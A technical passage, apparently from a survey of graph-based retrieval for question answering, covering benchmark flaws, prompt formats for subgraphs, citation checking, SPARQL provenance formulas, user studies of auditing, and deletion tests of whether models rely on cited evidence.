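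Zhang and colleagues were proposing a replacement benchmark, and some of their samples were small, but faults like these are easy to confirm. These faults also make high scores hard to interpret. Graph-constrained Reasoning scored 92.2 percent on WebQSP, far above the share of examples that the audit judged correct. One likely reason is that Freebase also contains the outdated answers, so a system can score well by reproducing them.

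The ranking of retrievers also changes between benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, Graph-constrained Reasoning led on ComplexWebQuestions with 75.8 percent, against 63.5 percent for SubgraphRAG. On GTSQA, SubgraphRAG led with 61.6 percent, against 49.9 percent for Graph-constrained Reasoning. The two-edge limit on paths accounts for some of this, since GTSQA has more long questions. The graphs that researchers usually supply with ComplexWebQuestions also extend only two steps from the seeds, although some of its questions need four.

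Researchers still use both older sets, as Jin and colleagues did in 2026. Differences of a point or two on WebQSP, such as some between Steiner-tree systems, are therefore weak evidence that one retriever is better than another.

Newer benchmarks also have faults. Dammu and colleagues' program checks that the evidence for each generated question exists in the graph and has language models judge whether it supports the answer, but it doesn't run a query to confirm the answer. Zhang and colleagues judged only 45 percent of a sample of 60 of these questions to be correct. They did run queries to confirm the answers in their own benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, and 289 of 300 sampled examples passed their audit. But Cattaneo and colleagues found that in 70.8 percent of its test questions, the supplied starting node was one of the answers.

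That flaw undermines the benchmark's comparison of retrievers, but not a simpler test in which Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the supporting triples directly. The triples raised the model's accuracy from 54.2 to 84.9 percent. It still got about 15 percent of the questions wrong, so complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

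## Writing the subgraph into the prompt and getting an answer that cites it

After selecting a subgraph, a program has to convert its nodes and edges into a form a language model can read. Most systems write them out as text, and some add a vector computed from the graph. The format affects how reliably the model cites its evidence and how easily a program can check the citations.

### Triples, tables and sentences

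The two facts that answer the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris could appear in a prompt in any of these forms:

| Format | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| List of triples | (Paris, capital of, France); (France, currency, Euro) |
| Node and edge tables | Nodes: 0, Paris; 1, France; 2, Euro. Edges: 0, capital of, 1; 1, currency, 2 |
| Sentences | Paris is the capital of France. The currency of France is the euro. |

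SubgraphRAG writes the subgraph into the prompt as a list of triples, and G-Retriever writes it as tables. G-Retriever numbers the nodes, which keeps Paris, France, separate from Paris, Texas, but it doesn't number the edges, so a model can't cite an edge by number.

Canedo compared seven formats, giving six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 50 triples for each question. Five formats produced almost identical answer scores, between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, which wrote relations only as Wikidata codes such as "P166" instead of "award received", scored 0.503 and 0.495. Their syntax also differed, so the codes may not fully explain the lower scores, but adding readable names is easy. The order of the triples made no measurable difference.

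The formats differed more in citation accuracy. Canedo asked the models to list the facts they had used, then measured the share of cited triples that matched one in the supplied subgraph. The share was 0.907 for a table of triples, 0.902 for short lines such as "France currency Euro", and 0.796 for Turtle, a standard notation for graph data. Turtle also had the highest answer score, so choosing a format by answer score alone would have meant choosing the worst one for citations.

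Fluent sentences carry a different risk, because rewording can make a false fact look true. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judges whether proposed triples are correct. In one case the model changed its verdict to "true" after the triple was reworded as the false sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". Models also tended to turn nonsensical triples into plausible sentences unless the prompt told them not to. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) shows that sentences can also help, with an example in which GPT-3.5 answered a common-sense question correctly from sentences but not from triples, although one case with an old model is weak evidence.

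Some systems summarise the subgraph for the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) distinguishes this from rewriting that keeps every fact. A summary is shorter, but one of its sentences may combine several edges, so a program can't always check a sentence by looking up a single edge.

A model may answer incorrectly even when the prompt clearly states the fact it needs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, asked Llama 2 7B 5,000 one-step questions about films and supplied the needed facts in lists of 20 triples. They grouped the answers by how strongly the model's attention focused on the shortest path to the answer and by how closely its internal state resembled the supplied facts. Error rates ranged from 5.0 to 22.2 percent across the groups. The researchers treat strong focus on the shortest path as a risky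 shortcut, but for a one-step question that path is normally the evidence. When the internal state resembled the facts only weakly, the error rate was 10.9 percent with focused attention and 22.2 percent without it.

### Adding a vector that only the model can read

G-Retriever gives the model the subgraph twice, as text and as a vector. A graph neural network first computes a vector for each node. The program averages these vectors, and a small network converts the average to the size that the language model uses for a token:

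g = average of the node vectors

v = MLP(g)

model input = [v; embedded text of the subgraph and question]

Here MLP is a multilayer perceptron, and the semicolon means v comes before the text. Llama 2 7B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so v has the same length and works like one extra token. In the main experiments, training adjusted the two smaller networks and left the language model unchanged.

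He and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and retrained it on WebQSP:

| Version | What the model received besides the question | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Vector and subgraph text | 70.49% |
| Without the final conversion | Vector straight from the graph network, and subgraph text | 69.70% |
| Without the text | Vector only | 56.96% |
| Without the graph network | Subgraph text and ten trained vectors that did not depend on the graph | 54.62% |

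Removing the text lowered the score by 13.5 points and removing the graph network lowered it by 15.9, so each contributed something the other did not. But both reduced versions scored below the 61.16 percent that untrained Llama 2 achieved from the question alone. The scoring may explain part of this. Li and colleagues, who developed SubgraphRAG, point out that the systems they compared it with, including G-Retriever, report a looser measure as Hit@1. It accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response, which favours models that write long answers with several guesses.

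A reader can inspect the text but not the vector, because the vector's 4,096 numbers have no plain meaning. No part of the vector corresponds to a particular edge, since it is an average over all the nodes. The model could therefore cite one line of text while relying on information from the vector. The vector also complicates a use test, since an edge deleted only from the text would still influence the answer through the vector. Developers also can't use this method with an online model that accepts only text.

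### A prompt that asks for a citation with every claim

For an answer that people will check, text with an identifier for each edge is the simplest choice. Here is a complete prompt for the toy graph, using the three edges that begin at Paris or France:

```
Answer the question using only the facts listed below.

Write each step as a separate claim. Under each claim, give the
identifier of the fact that supports it and copy the fact exactly.
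If a claim needs more than one fact, list each of them.

If the facts do not establish the answer, write "Answer:
insufficient evidence" and say which fact is missing.

Facts
E1 (Paris, capital of, France)
E2 (France, currency, Euro)
E3 (France, former currency, French franc)

Question
What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?
```

A good answer would be:

```
Claim: Paris is the capital of France.
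Evidence: E1 (Paris, capital of, France)

Claim: The currency of France is the euro.
Evidence: E2 (France, currency, Euro)

Answer: Euro
```

If retrieval had missed E2, the model should not offer the franc from E3 or supply the euro from memory. It should write:

```
Claim: Paris is the capital of France.
Evidence: E1 (Paris, capital of, France)

Answer: insufficient evidence
Missing: the current currency of France
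```

Identifiers give the model and the checking program the same name for each fact. Without them, a checker can reject valid citations. One format in Canedo's study was Cypher, which labels nodes with variables such as "n0". Models cited those variables, but the scoring program compared citations with the nodes' names and gave them no credit. After Canedo corrected this, the share of matching citations for Cypher rose from 0.686 to 0.839. Having the model copy the fact as well helps guard against it writing the wrong number.

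The prompt lets the model cite several triples for one claim because some graphs split a single fact across edges. In one of SubgraphRAG's examples, Barack Obama's membership of the Democratic Party takes two Freebase triples, one from Obama to an artificial node and another from that node to the party. If the model cited only the first, the reader would see the node's meaningless code instead of the party's name.

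In Canedo's tests, asking for evidence before the answer raised the share of matching citations by 0.028 but lowered the answer score by 0.021. A separate instruction to think step by step lowered scores on questions with two to four steps by 0.020 to 0.043, so writing out claims may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

Telling models to use only the listed facts has a much larger effect when the prompt lists no facts. Canedo replaced the facts with a statement that none were available. Models told to use only the provided facts scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 for models told to answer as best they could. The models mostly followed the restriction, even though the prompt didn't offer "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Canedo could not determine whether the instruction lowers or raises the score when the right facts are present. On the same responses, it lowered the score by 0.045 or raised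 it by 0.039, depending on how the scoring program read free-form answers.

### Rejecting citations to missing facts

A program can run the existence check on this answer without another model. It reads each evidence line, looks up the identifier in the list it supplied for this question, and compares the copied fact with the original. It should also reject a claim with no evidence line. These are some possible results:

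| Evidence line | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E2 (France, currency, Euro) | Pass | The identifier and the fact match |
| E7 (France, currency, Euro) | Reject | The list has no E7 |
| E2 (Paris, currency, Euro) | Reject | The subject of E2 is France |
| E4 (Bern, capital of, Switzerland) | Reject | The fact is in the graph, but the model never received it |
| E3 (France, former currency, French franc) | Pass | The fact matches, though it doesn't establish the current currency |

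As the last row shows, an answer that passes still needs the support and source checks.

If any line fails, the program can prompt the model again or mark the answer as unverified. Deleting only the bad citation would be worse, because it would leave an unsupported claim that looks finished.

*MemAdapter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that retrieves facts from an AI agent's memory, applies a similar rule when extracting evidence. To create training data, a large model turns a set of documents into a graph with nodes numbered N1, N2 and so on, then extracts the nodes and edges that help answer a question. Each node must keep its original number and description, and each edge its original ends and relation. The prompt includes a warning that the output will be rejected if it contains any node or edge absent from the full graph. The rule applies to examples used to train a smaller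 retrieval model, not to the answers users see, but cited answers can be checked against the full graph in the same way.

### SubgraphRAG's prompt and its tests of grounding

SubgraphRAG's prompt is less strict. Its instructions are to answer from the retrieved triples and to put each answer on a line beginning "ans:". It includes one worked example, for the question of when the team with the mascot Lou Seal won the World Series. The example answer identifies the team as the San Francisco Giants and then finds the years, explaining at each step what the triples show. The triples have no identifiers, so the model describes its evidence in prose, which a program can't easily look up.

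Li and colleagues tested grounding partly by counting correct answers that were missing from the retrieved triples, a sign that the model knew them from training. On ComplexWebQuestions, these made up about 1 percent of SubgraphRAG's correct answers and 10 to 12 percent of RoG's. But SubgraphRAG supplied 100 triples, and a long list is more likely to contain the answer even if the model doesn't use it.

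An answer's presence in the retrieved triples is weak evidence that it is right. With Llama 3.1 8B, SubgraphRAG gave 2,417 wrong answers to questions whose correct answers were in the graph. All but 98 of those wrong answers appeared in the retrieved triples.

The researchers also measured how often SubgraphRAG declined to answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it declined 7 percent of the ComplexWebQuestions questions whose answers were in the graph and 29 percent of those whose answers were not. On WebQSP, the figures were 2 and 19 percent. SubgraphRAG did better than RoG, which never declined, but it still answered most of the questions it should have declined. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, declined only 20 percent of the unanswerable questions in ComplexWebQuestions. The prompt didn't mention declining as an option, and mentioning it might have raised these rates.

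The longer lists helped GPT-4o-mini find more correct answers, but apparently also led it to give more wrong ones. Li and colleagues used a score that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, scaled to run from 0 to 100. On ComplexWebQuestions questions whose answers were in the graph, this score fell from 64.2 with 100 triples to 62.8 with 500.

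Some of the published explanations sound better grounded than they are. When asked what Jesse James was killed with, the model found that the cause of death was assassination and that the graph lists several kinds, including assassination by firearm and assassination made to look like an accident or suicide. It concluded that the weapon was a firearm. That is correct, but none of the facts it described show which kind of assassination this was. If the prompt had required a citation for each claim, a reader could have seen more easily that the last step lacked one.

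### How often cited facts exist

He and colleagues tested citations on graphs that describe photographs. They asked models to answer questions and list the nodes or edges that supported each answer, then checked by hand whether those nodes and edges were in the graph. They reviewed 100 responses from G-Retriever and 100 from a baseline that received the graph only as a vector. Asked what animal was in the bushes, the baseline answered "deer" and cited invented edges, while G-Retriever correctly answered "elephant" and described the edge connecting it to the bushes.

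| Measure | Vector-only baseline | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Cited nodes that exist | 31% | 77% |
| Cited edges that exist | 12% | 76% |
| Responses in which every cited node and edge exists | 8% | 62% |

The share of responses with at least one invalid citation fell from 92 to 38 percent, a drop of 54 percentage points. The paper describes this as a 54 percent reduction in hallucinations, but the relative reduction is 59 percent.

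The comparison also can't show that selecting a subgraph caused the improvement, because G-Retriever received the node and relation names as text it could copy, while the baseline had to recover them from a single vector. He and colleagues chose this baseline because, they write, the full graph's text consistently exceeds models' input limits. But these graphs averaged only 1,396 tokens, and Llama 2's input limit is 4,096. A fairer test of selection would have given one model the text of the whole graph and another the text of the selected subgraph.

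The test checked only whether the cited graph elements existed. A response could cite a real edge between the elephant and some grass as evidence that the elephant was in the bushes, and every citation would count as valid.

In Canedo's more recent measurements, an average of 85 percent of cited triples matched the supplied subgraph across the six models and seven formats. This isn't directly comparable with G-Retriever's 76 percent for edges, because the questions differed and Canedo's program accepted approximate matches. Some of the failures may also be scoring errors, like the ones Canedo found for Cypher. But if the failures are real and independent, an answer with three citations would have all three match only about 73 percent of the time, even at the 90 percent rate for short lines of text.

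## Checking a cited answer against the graph and the source text

A program can handle the existence check, but the support and source checks take longer. A reader who skims the evidence may approve an answer because it looks familiar. A fixed procedure helps by requiring a separate verdict on each claim.

### A procedure for a reader or auditor

Suppose the answer is "The country whose capital is Paris has used the euro since 2002", and it cites E1 (Paris, capital of, France) and E2 (France, currency, Euro). An auditor would work through five steps:

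| Step | What a program can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer into claims | Whether each listed claim has an evidence line | Whether one sentence contains several claims |
| 2. Match each claim to its cited edges | Whether the model received those edges | Whether the claim and the edges concern the same thing |
| 3. Test whether the edges together establish the claim | Whether the edges share the right nodes and point the right way | Whether the relation means what the question means |
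| 4. Open the source of each edge | Whether the quoted words are at the recorded position | Whether those words mean what the triple states |
| 5. Record the verdict | Whether every claim has a verdict | Which verdict is right |

In step 3, the auditor uses only the cited edges and assumes they are true. If they still wouldn't establish the claim, the auditor doesn't need to open the sources. In step 4, the auditor usually has to read the lines around the quoted words, because a heading or an earlier sentence may show that the passage is about another country.

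A language model can make these judgements too, and someone with thousands of answers to check may have no alternative. But it can misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, so people should check a sample of its judgements.

The example sentence contains three claims. If the article on file for E2 turns out to be about Germany, the auditor's record would look like this:

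| Claim | Cited edge | Does the edge establish it? | Does the source state the edge? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | E1 | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| France uses the euro | E2 | Yes | No, the article is about Germany | Not established |
| France has used it since 2002 | None | – | – | Not established |

The auditor probably knows that France uses the euro, but the verdict is only about the evidence. "False" would also be wrong, because nothing in the article contradicts the claim. The record should also give each source's version and a short reason for the verdict, so that a second auditor who disagrees can see where.

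### Letting a database compute the answer

In a stricter design, a language model translates the question into a database query, and the database computes the answer. The query language is usually SPARQL, in which a query is a set of triples with gaps and the database returns every value that fills the gaps consistently. The question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris becomes:

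```
SELECT ?currency WHERE {
  :Paris    :capitalOf  ?country .
  ?country  :currency   ?currency
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill, and the same country has to fill both places marked "?country". Only France fits in the toy graph, so the database returns the euro. It doesn't return the French franc, because a different relation connects the franc to France. Unlike a language model, the database can't answer from memory. The answer can still be wrong if the graph contains a wrong fact or the model wrote the wrong query, but an auditor can inspect both the graph and the query.

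The database can also record how it reached each result. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) proposed giving every stored fact a symbol and attaching a formula of these symbols, called how-provenance, to each result. In the formula, multiplication means the query used facts together, and addition means it found alternative derivations.

Suppose one passage states that Paris is the capital of France, and two other passages each state that France's currency is the euro. Let p stand for the capital fact and e₁ and e₂ for the two records of the currency fact. The formula for "Euro" is

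p × e₁ + p × e₂ = p × (e₁ + e₂)

We find the effect of deleting a fact by replacing its symbol with 0 and every other symbol with 1. The result is the number of derivations that remain.

| Deleted | Calculation | Result of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | Euro, by two derivations |
| e₁ | 1 × (0 + 1) = 1 | Euro, by one derivation |
| e₂ | 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 | Euro, by one derivation |
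| e₁ and e₂ | 1 × (0 + 0) = 0 | No answer |
| p | 0 × (1 + 1) = 0 | No answer |

An auditor with little time should therefore check p first, because the answer depends on it whichever currency record is right. The auditor couldn't tell this from a plain list of the three facts. Green and colleagues give an example in which two query results depend on the same two facts, r and s, but have different formulas, 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r is unreliable and we set it to 0, the first formula becomes 0 and the second becomes 2s², so only the second result still has support.

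Withdrawing a document differs from deleting a fact because it can remove several facts at once. If the passage behind p also supplied e₁, as the sentence "France, whose capital is Paris, replaced the franc with the euro" would, withdrawing it removes both facts, and the answer is lost even though e₂ remains.

Shared facts also complicate estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose p has a 0.9 chance of being correct, e₁ has 0.8 and e₂ has 0.7, all independently. The answer holds if p is correct and at least one currency record is:

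0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.846

Treating the two derivations as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.63), or about 0.896, which is too high because both derivations fail if p is wrong. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute the exact probability through an ordinary SPARQL database. In its example, two chains of drug interactions lead from aspirin to omeprazole and share one link. The exact method gives 0.774, compared with 0.831 when the chains are treated as independent.

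Some queries depend on a fact being absent. For example, a query might ask for a currency of France that has no recorded end date, so adding an end date would remove the answer. Multiplication and addition can't express this, so later versions of how-provenance add a form of subtraction. Asma, Hernández and colleagues, in *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries*, include it in NPCS, a method that rewrites a query so that an existing database returns the formulas along with the results. They report that this adds around 10 percent to the running time. The method requires every triple to have its own identifier.

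### Tracing the answer to exact words

An auditor can use a formula to find the relevant facts in the graph, but checking them against the source requires the text itself. El Amrani and Galárraga connect facts in the graph to the source text in GraphRAGProv, a demonstration system from October 2026.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each passage and extracts triples, quoting the words that support each subject, relation and object. An ordinary program searches the passage for each quotation and stores its exact position. If the program can't find the words, it prompts the model for a correction, and it never accepts a quotation it hasn't located as exact evidence. When two passages yield the same triple, the system keeps two records with separate identifiers, which makes a formula such as p × (e₁ + e₂) possible.

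For example, the model can extract (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese) from "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director". The word "nationality" isn't in the sentence, so the model has inferred the relation from the adjective. The program can confirm that "Lebanese" appears at the position given in the record. Deciding whether the adjective describes Alaouié's nationality takes judgement, though this case is easy.

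To answer a question, the same model writes a SPARQL query, NPCS rewrites it, and the database returns the answer with its formula. A user can select any symbol in the formula to see the corresponding triple and the highlighted words in the source text. The system has no fallback, so the user gets no answer if the query finds nothing.

El Amrani and Galárraga ran the system on 200 questions from each of two multi-hop collections, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and counted how many reached each stage:

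| Stage | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| The query ran | 200 | 198 |
| The query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| The system recovered the formula | 193 | 118 |
| Every fact in the formula led to exact source text | 193 | 118 |

Whenever the system recovered a formula, it could trace every fact in that formula to the text. But these numbers don't measure accuracy, because the model had the expected answer and the collection's reasoning evidence while it built the graphs and wrote the queries. Each graph also came only from passages already known to support the answer, and the researchers kept the first query that passed basic checks and ran, whether or not its answer was right.

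Even with this help, 66 of the MuSiQue questions went unanswered. A system not given the answers would probably leave many more unanswered. El Amrani and Galárraga cite KAG, an earlier system that answered only 34 percent of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 18 percent of MuSiQue questions from its graph, and used text retrieval when the graph had no answer. KAG works differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

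### What inspecting the traces revealed

One question asks which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The system correctly answered "India". The word "Indian" is in the passage at the recorded position, but there it describes the film. The model attached it to the director, so the graph contains an edge that would support the answer but that the source doesn't state. A program that only confirms the position of a quotation would pass this trace.

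The question about the game *Labyrinth* is when its publisher ceased operating. The system gave the correct year, 1986, and the sources support both facts it used, but the query never established that the company, Acornsoft, published the game. The model may have skipped this step because it already had the expected answer and evidence. The formula accurately recorded the computation, but the result fails the support check because the computation didn't answer the question. The auditor can catch this by comparing the query with the question clause by clause.

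The third case concerned the birth date of Aldobrandino's father. The graph contained the father's identity and his date of birth, but under two different identifiers, so the query couldn't connect them and returned nothing. Without an answer, there was no formula to follow, and the researchers found the duplicate only by examining the graph and the query directly. An auditor who reviews only a system's answers will miss errors of this kind.

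Auditors can also reject sufficient evidence if they require every passage on a reference list. For example, one question asks for the source of the river that the Caledon River flows into. The benchmark lists two supporting passages, but the system derived the answer from one passage that contains both facts needed.

El Amrani and Galárraga chose these cases as illustrations. They show that a person can use traces to find errors, but they don't report how many of the 311 complete traces contain such errors or how long it takes to find them.

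### Deciding what the evidence has to establish

The *Labyrinth* query might not have passed if someone had first listed the facts the question required. *EviGraph* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list for recommendations of public services in Hong Kong. In its example, a family needs occasional child care next month. A nursery's record may show that it has kindergarten places now, which is relevant but doesn't justify a recommendation because the service and the date are different.

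Their system sorts the requirements of each request by whether they are critical. Eligibility rules, such as an age limit, are critical, and so is evidence that the service meets the need. Paperwork and preferences are not. The decision then follows three rules:

- Exclude the service if the evidence shows that the family fails an eligibility rule.
- Recommend it if the evidence establishes every critical requirement.
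- Otherwise, mark it as needing verification.

A missing medical form therefore stays in the explanation as something to follow up and doesn't block the recommendation. Missing evidence about a child's age doesn't exclude the family either, because only evidence that it fails a requirement can exclude it.

A language model interprets the request and proposes which evidence meets which requirement. An ordinary program then rejects any evidence from the wrong provider, service or period. In the currency question, the same date check would reject the edge about the French franc.

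Zhou and colleagues tested several methods on requests for which 84 services should have been recommended. Methods that needed a language model used GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Deserving services recommended | Recommendations without support |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the evidence and decides | 100% | 91% |
| Every requirement counts as critical | 0% | – |
| EviGraph without a second review | 94% | 0% |
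| EviGraph with a second review | 87% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 100% | 0% |

Treating every gap as decisive blocked every recommendation, good or bad. Separating critical requirements from the rest restored most of the good ones.

The second review used the language model again to look for faults in recommendations that had already passed the program's checks. Across all three test sets, it withdrew 21 of 238 recommendations, and all 21 had been supported. The review changed none of the decision scores with Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were no unsupported recommendations for it to catch, so these results don't show that such reviews are useless. They do show that an extra check can remove correct answers, and developers should count these as well as the errors it removes.

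The success of the fixed rules limits what the study can show about language models. A program generated the requests, so another program could parse them easily, and real families would write less predictably. Automated rules also supplied the "correct" decisions, and no person reviewed them. Every deserving service was a kindergarten with a vacancy. EviGraph's results also varied between runs. Across three development runs, it recommended an average of 83 percent of the deserving services in the basic set, but only 69 percent in the worst run.

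### Checking only what the reader received

An auditor with access to the whole graph can mistake incomplete citations for sufficient evidence. Suppose an answer cites only (France, currency, Euro). The auditor searches the graph, finds (Paris, capital of, France), and concludes that the evidence is sufficient. The graph does support the answer, but the reader never received the fact that connects France to the question.

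*OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing the same condition separately on three sets of facts: everything in the graph, the facts recorded as support for a finding, and the facts delivered to the reader. A test can't fill in facts missing from its set with facts from a larger one. Each test is positive if some combination of facts meets the condition, false if the needed facts are present but don't meet it, and unknown if facts are missing. For the answer that cites only the currency edge, the result would be positive for the graph and unknown for the facts delivered to the reader.

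The researchers found this fault in their own earlier software, which analyses company shares. One rule flagged a company if either its share price moved sharply around an announcement or its trading volume was at least 1.5 times the usual level. In two cases, the software flagged a company because of its trading volume but attached only the price data, which didn't meet the threshold. Both findings followed from the graph, but a reader could not have confirmed them from the explanation. The attached evidence was sufficient to confirm 19 of 21 findings before the repair and all 21 afterwards.

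Nasir and colleagues also applied the method to waiting times for treatment in England. Of 532 healthcare providers with data for August 2026, 91 met a 92 percent standard and 441 did not. These counts matched the publisher's workbook. One more provider was listed without available data. The program reported its status as unavailable instead of recording a zero, which would have counted the provider as failing the standard.

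The method suits conditions that compare numbers, and someone has to write out the required facts for each type of finding. It can't determine whether a query interprets an open question correctly. It tests whether the delivered observations are sufficient, but not whether their sources are right. The researchers found scaling errors when they checked the sources of their financial data. They haven't tested whether the audit helps people.

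### Whether people shown a subgraph catch more errors

All these tools depend on someone using them carefully. There is little research on whether people do, and the few studies of graph evidence are small and give reasons to doubt it.

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, a system that turns questions into SPARQL queries. LinkQ shows each query as a diagram, explains it in words and displays the results as a table and a graph. All the participants had experience with knowledge graphs and language models. The researchers warned them that the system would make mistakes and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong.

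Participants still often trusted wrong answers. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant thought the film was older but suggested that the sequel might have won. When it wrongly reported no security flaws in Google Chrome, another reasoned that a well-supported browser probably had none. People who knew graphs well tended to accept an answer if the query diagram looked plausible, sometimes before running the query. The researchers think the most popular display, a diagram of the system's progress through its steps, probably did the most to create false confidence.

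Seven participants checked answers by following links to the underlying records, five cross-checked related facts, and four accepted answers without trying to verify them. Nobody used the graph of the results as their main view, and everyone preferred the table. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the diagrams affected how many errors participants caught.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) began *VArify* with a similar observation. They gave five graduate students a chatbot with tables of the entities and triples it had retrieved, and planted errors such as reversing the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Participants typically read the answer first and then searched the table for matching words. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information", and another accepted an answer because it looked generic enough. Participants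 also struggled to piece together chains of facts from separate rows, and some wrongly took the order of the rows as a sign of importance.

The researchers then built a system that shows a summary of the evidence before it reveals the answer. It also displays the subgraph and lets users open the source sentence behind an edge. Six people trained in food science tried it, this time without planted errors. One doubted an edge indicating that blueberries contain curcumin, opened its source, and found that experimenters had injected curcumin into the fruit. The same person got few results for heart disease, traced the problem to a wrong match with "pulmonary heart disease", and got more useful results after correcting it. But another participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the checkbox that revealed it.

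In the blueberry case, the participant knew the subject and opened the source because the claim seemed improbable. A wrong edge that sounded reasonable might have gone unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also point out that users get no warning when the system fails to retrieve relevant information they don't already know. An auditor can approve every cited edge and still miss a newer document that overturns the answer.

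Neither study measured whether showing a subgraph improves error detection. *XGraphRAG* (2025) set out to compare two interfaces, but both display retrieved entities and relationships as a graph, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of showing a graph.

A better experiment might find effects similar to those found for text explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people assigned to see a model's reasoning traces or explanations written afterwards were more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only explanations with arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the participants could not verify the answers, whereas someone with a cited subgraph can open the sources.

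For the currency question, an interface based on that result might show the edge about the French franc beside the edge about the euro and let the reader choose which one answers the question. Nobody has yet tested this with graphs. Lee and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison with planted errors, which could measure how many errors each group catches. It would also need to count the correct answers that people reject, because readers who were suspicious of everything would catch every planted error.

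## Testing whether the model used the evidence it cites

An answer can pass the existence, support and source checks even if the model wrote it from memory and added fitting citations afterwards. If someone later corrects the graph, the model may still give the old answer. The use test checks for this problem by changing the graph and asking the same question again.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to solve this. Khan and Bhuyan compared a 7-billion-parameter model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents moved their citations to passages with planted words about as often as the original model did. On one of the four question sets, one agent did so 3 percentage points more often. The experiment would probably have detected a 7-point improvement. However, every model received the same five passages, so the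 training might still help when agents search for themselves.

### Necessary, sufficient and complete evidence

Let G be the graph the system can search, V the part the model saw, and C the part it cited. Three edits test three properties of C:

| Property of the cited evidence | Edit to the graph | Result if the evidence has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the model needs it to reach the answer | Delete C | The answer changes |
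| Sufficient: the model can reach the answer from it alone | Delete everything except C | The answer stays the same |
| Complete: nothing else the model saw affected the answer | Delete the part of V outside C | The answer stays the same |

Suppose the model receives the three edges that begin at Paris or France, answers "Euro" and cites only (France, currency, Euro). The cited edge was necessary if the model declines to answer without it. If the model also declines when given only that edge, the edge was not sufficient, because it doesn't connect France to Paris.

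Sufficiency for a model is a weaker standard than the support check. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may answer "Euro" from the currency edge alone. That edge would pass the sufficiency test, but a reader relying on the citation couldn't confirm the answer.

When a model receives the whole retrieved subgraph in a single prompt, the edits for sufficiency and completeness are identical. They differ for an agent that explores only part of a large graph. After the completeness edit, the agent can still search the parts it didn't visit the first time and may find another route to the answer.

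### What an unchanged answer can mean

A model that still answers "Euro" after the edge (France, currency, Euro) is removed may have used that edge when it was present and relied on what it learned in training only once it was gone. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their account of faithful citation. They expect a change to the cited document to alter either the answer or the way the model reaches it, and comparing answers reveals only the first kind of change.

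The graph may also contain a second record of the same fact, which would still support the answer even if the model had relied on the deleted record.

Changing the answer in the graph avoids some of this ambiguity. For example, we can replace every copy of (France, currency, Euro) with (France, currency, Swiss franc). If the model then answers "Swiss franc", it probably used the edge, since it is unlikely to have learned that answer in training. It has relied on its training instead of the graph if it still answers "Euro".

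### Removing what an agent cited

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (May 2026), Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz ran all three tests on agents. They chose 30 multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and built a graph of 1,815 entities from the accompanying paragraphs. Their agent, which ran on Mistral-Small-4, could search for entities, list their neighbours and read linked passages before submitting an answer with citations. It visited an average of 11.9 entities per question and cited 1.9.

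The model had answered five of the questions correctly without sources, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 25. For each question, they sorted the entities into cited, visited but uncited, and never visited. They then edited the graph and started a fresh agent on the same question.

They also tested two stricter agents. One had to submit its evidence for validation before it could answer, and the other could cite only entities it had visited. A fourth system retrieved part of the graph in one step, with no agent. The table shows the share of the 25 questions that each system answered correctly:

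| Graph | Free agent | Evidence-first agent | Visited-only agent | One-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Random removal | 84% | 76% | 80% | 59% |
| Only cited entities left | 68% | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| All entities left, but only cited ones have readable text | 72% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% | 56% |

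The evidence for necessity is the strongest. The free agent answered 9 of 25 questions correctly without the cited entities, compared with 21 after random removal, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 76 to 84 percent after random removal is only two questions, so it doesn't show that removing entities at random helps.

Removing the cited entities changed 76 percent of the free agent's answers, while random removal changed about 31 percent. The first figure alone would overstate how much the citations mattered, because some answers change whenever an agent starts again on a slightly different graph.

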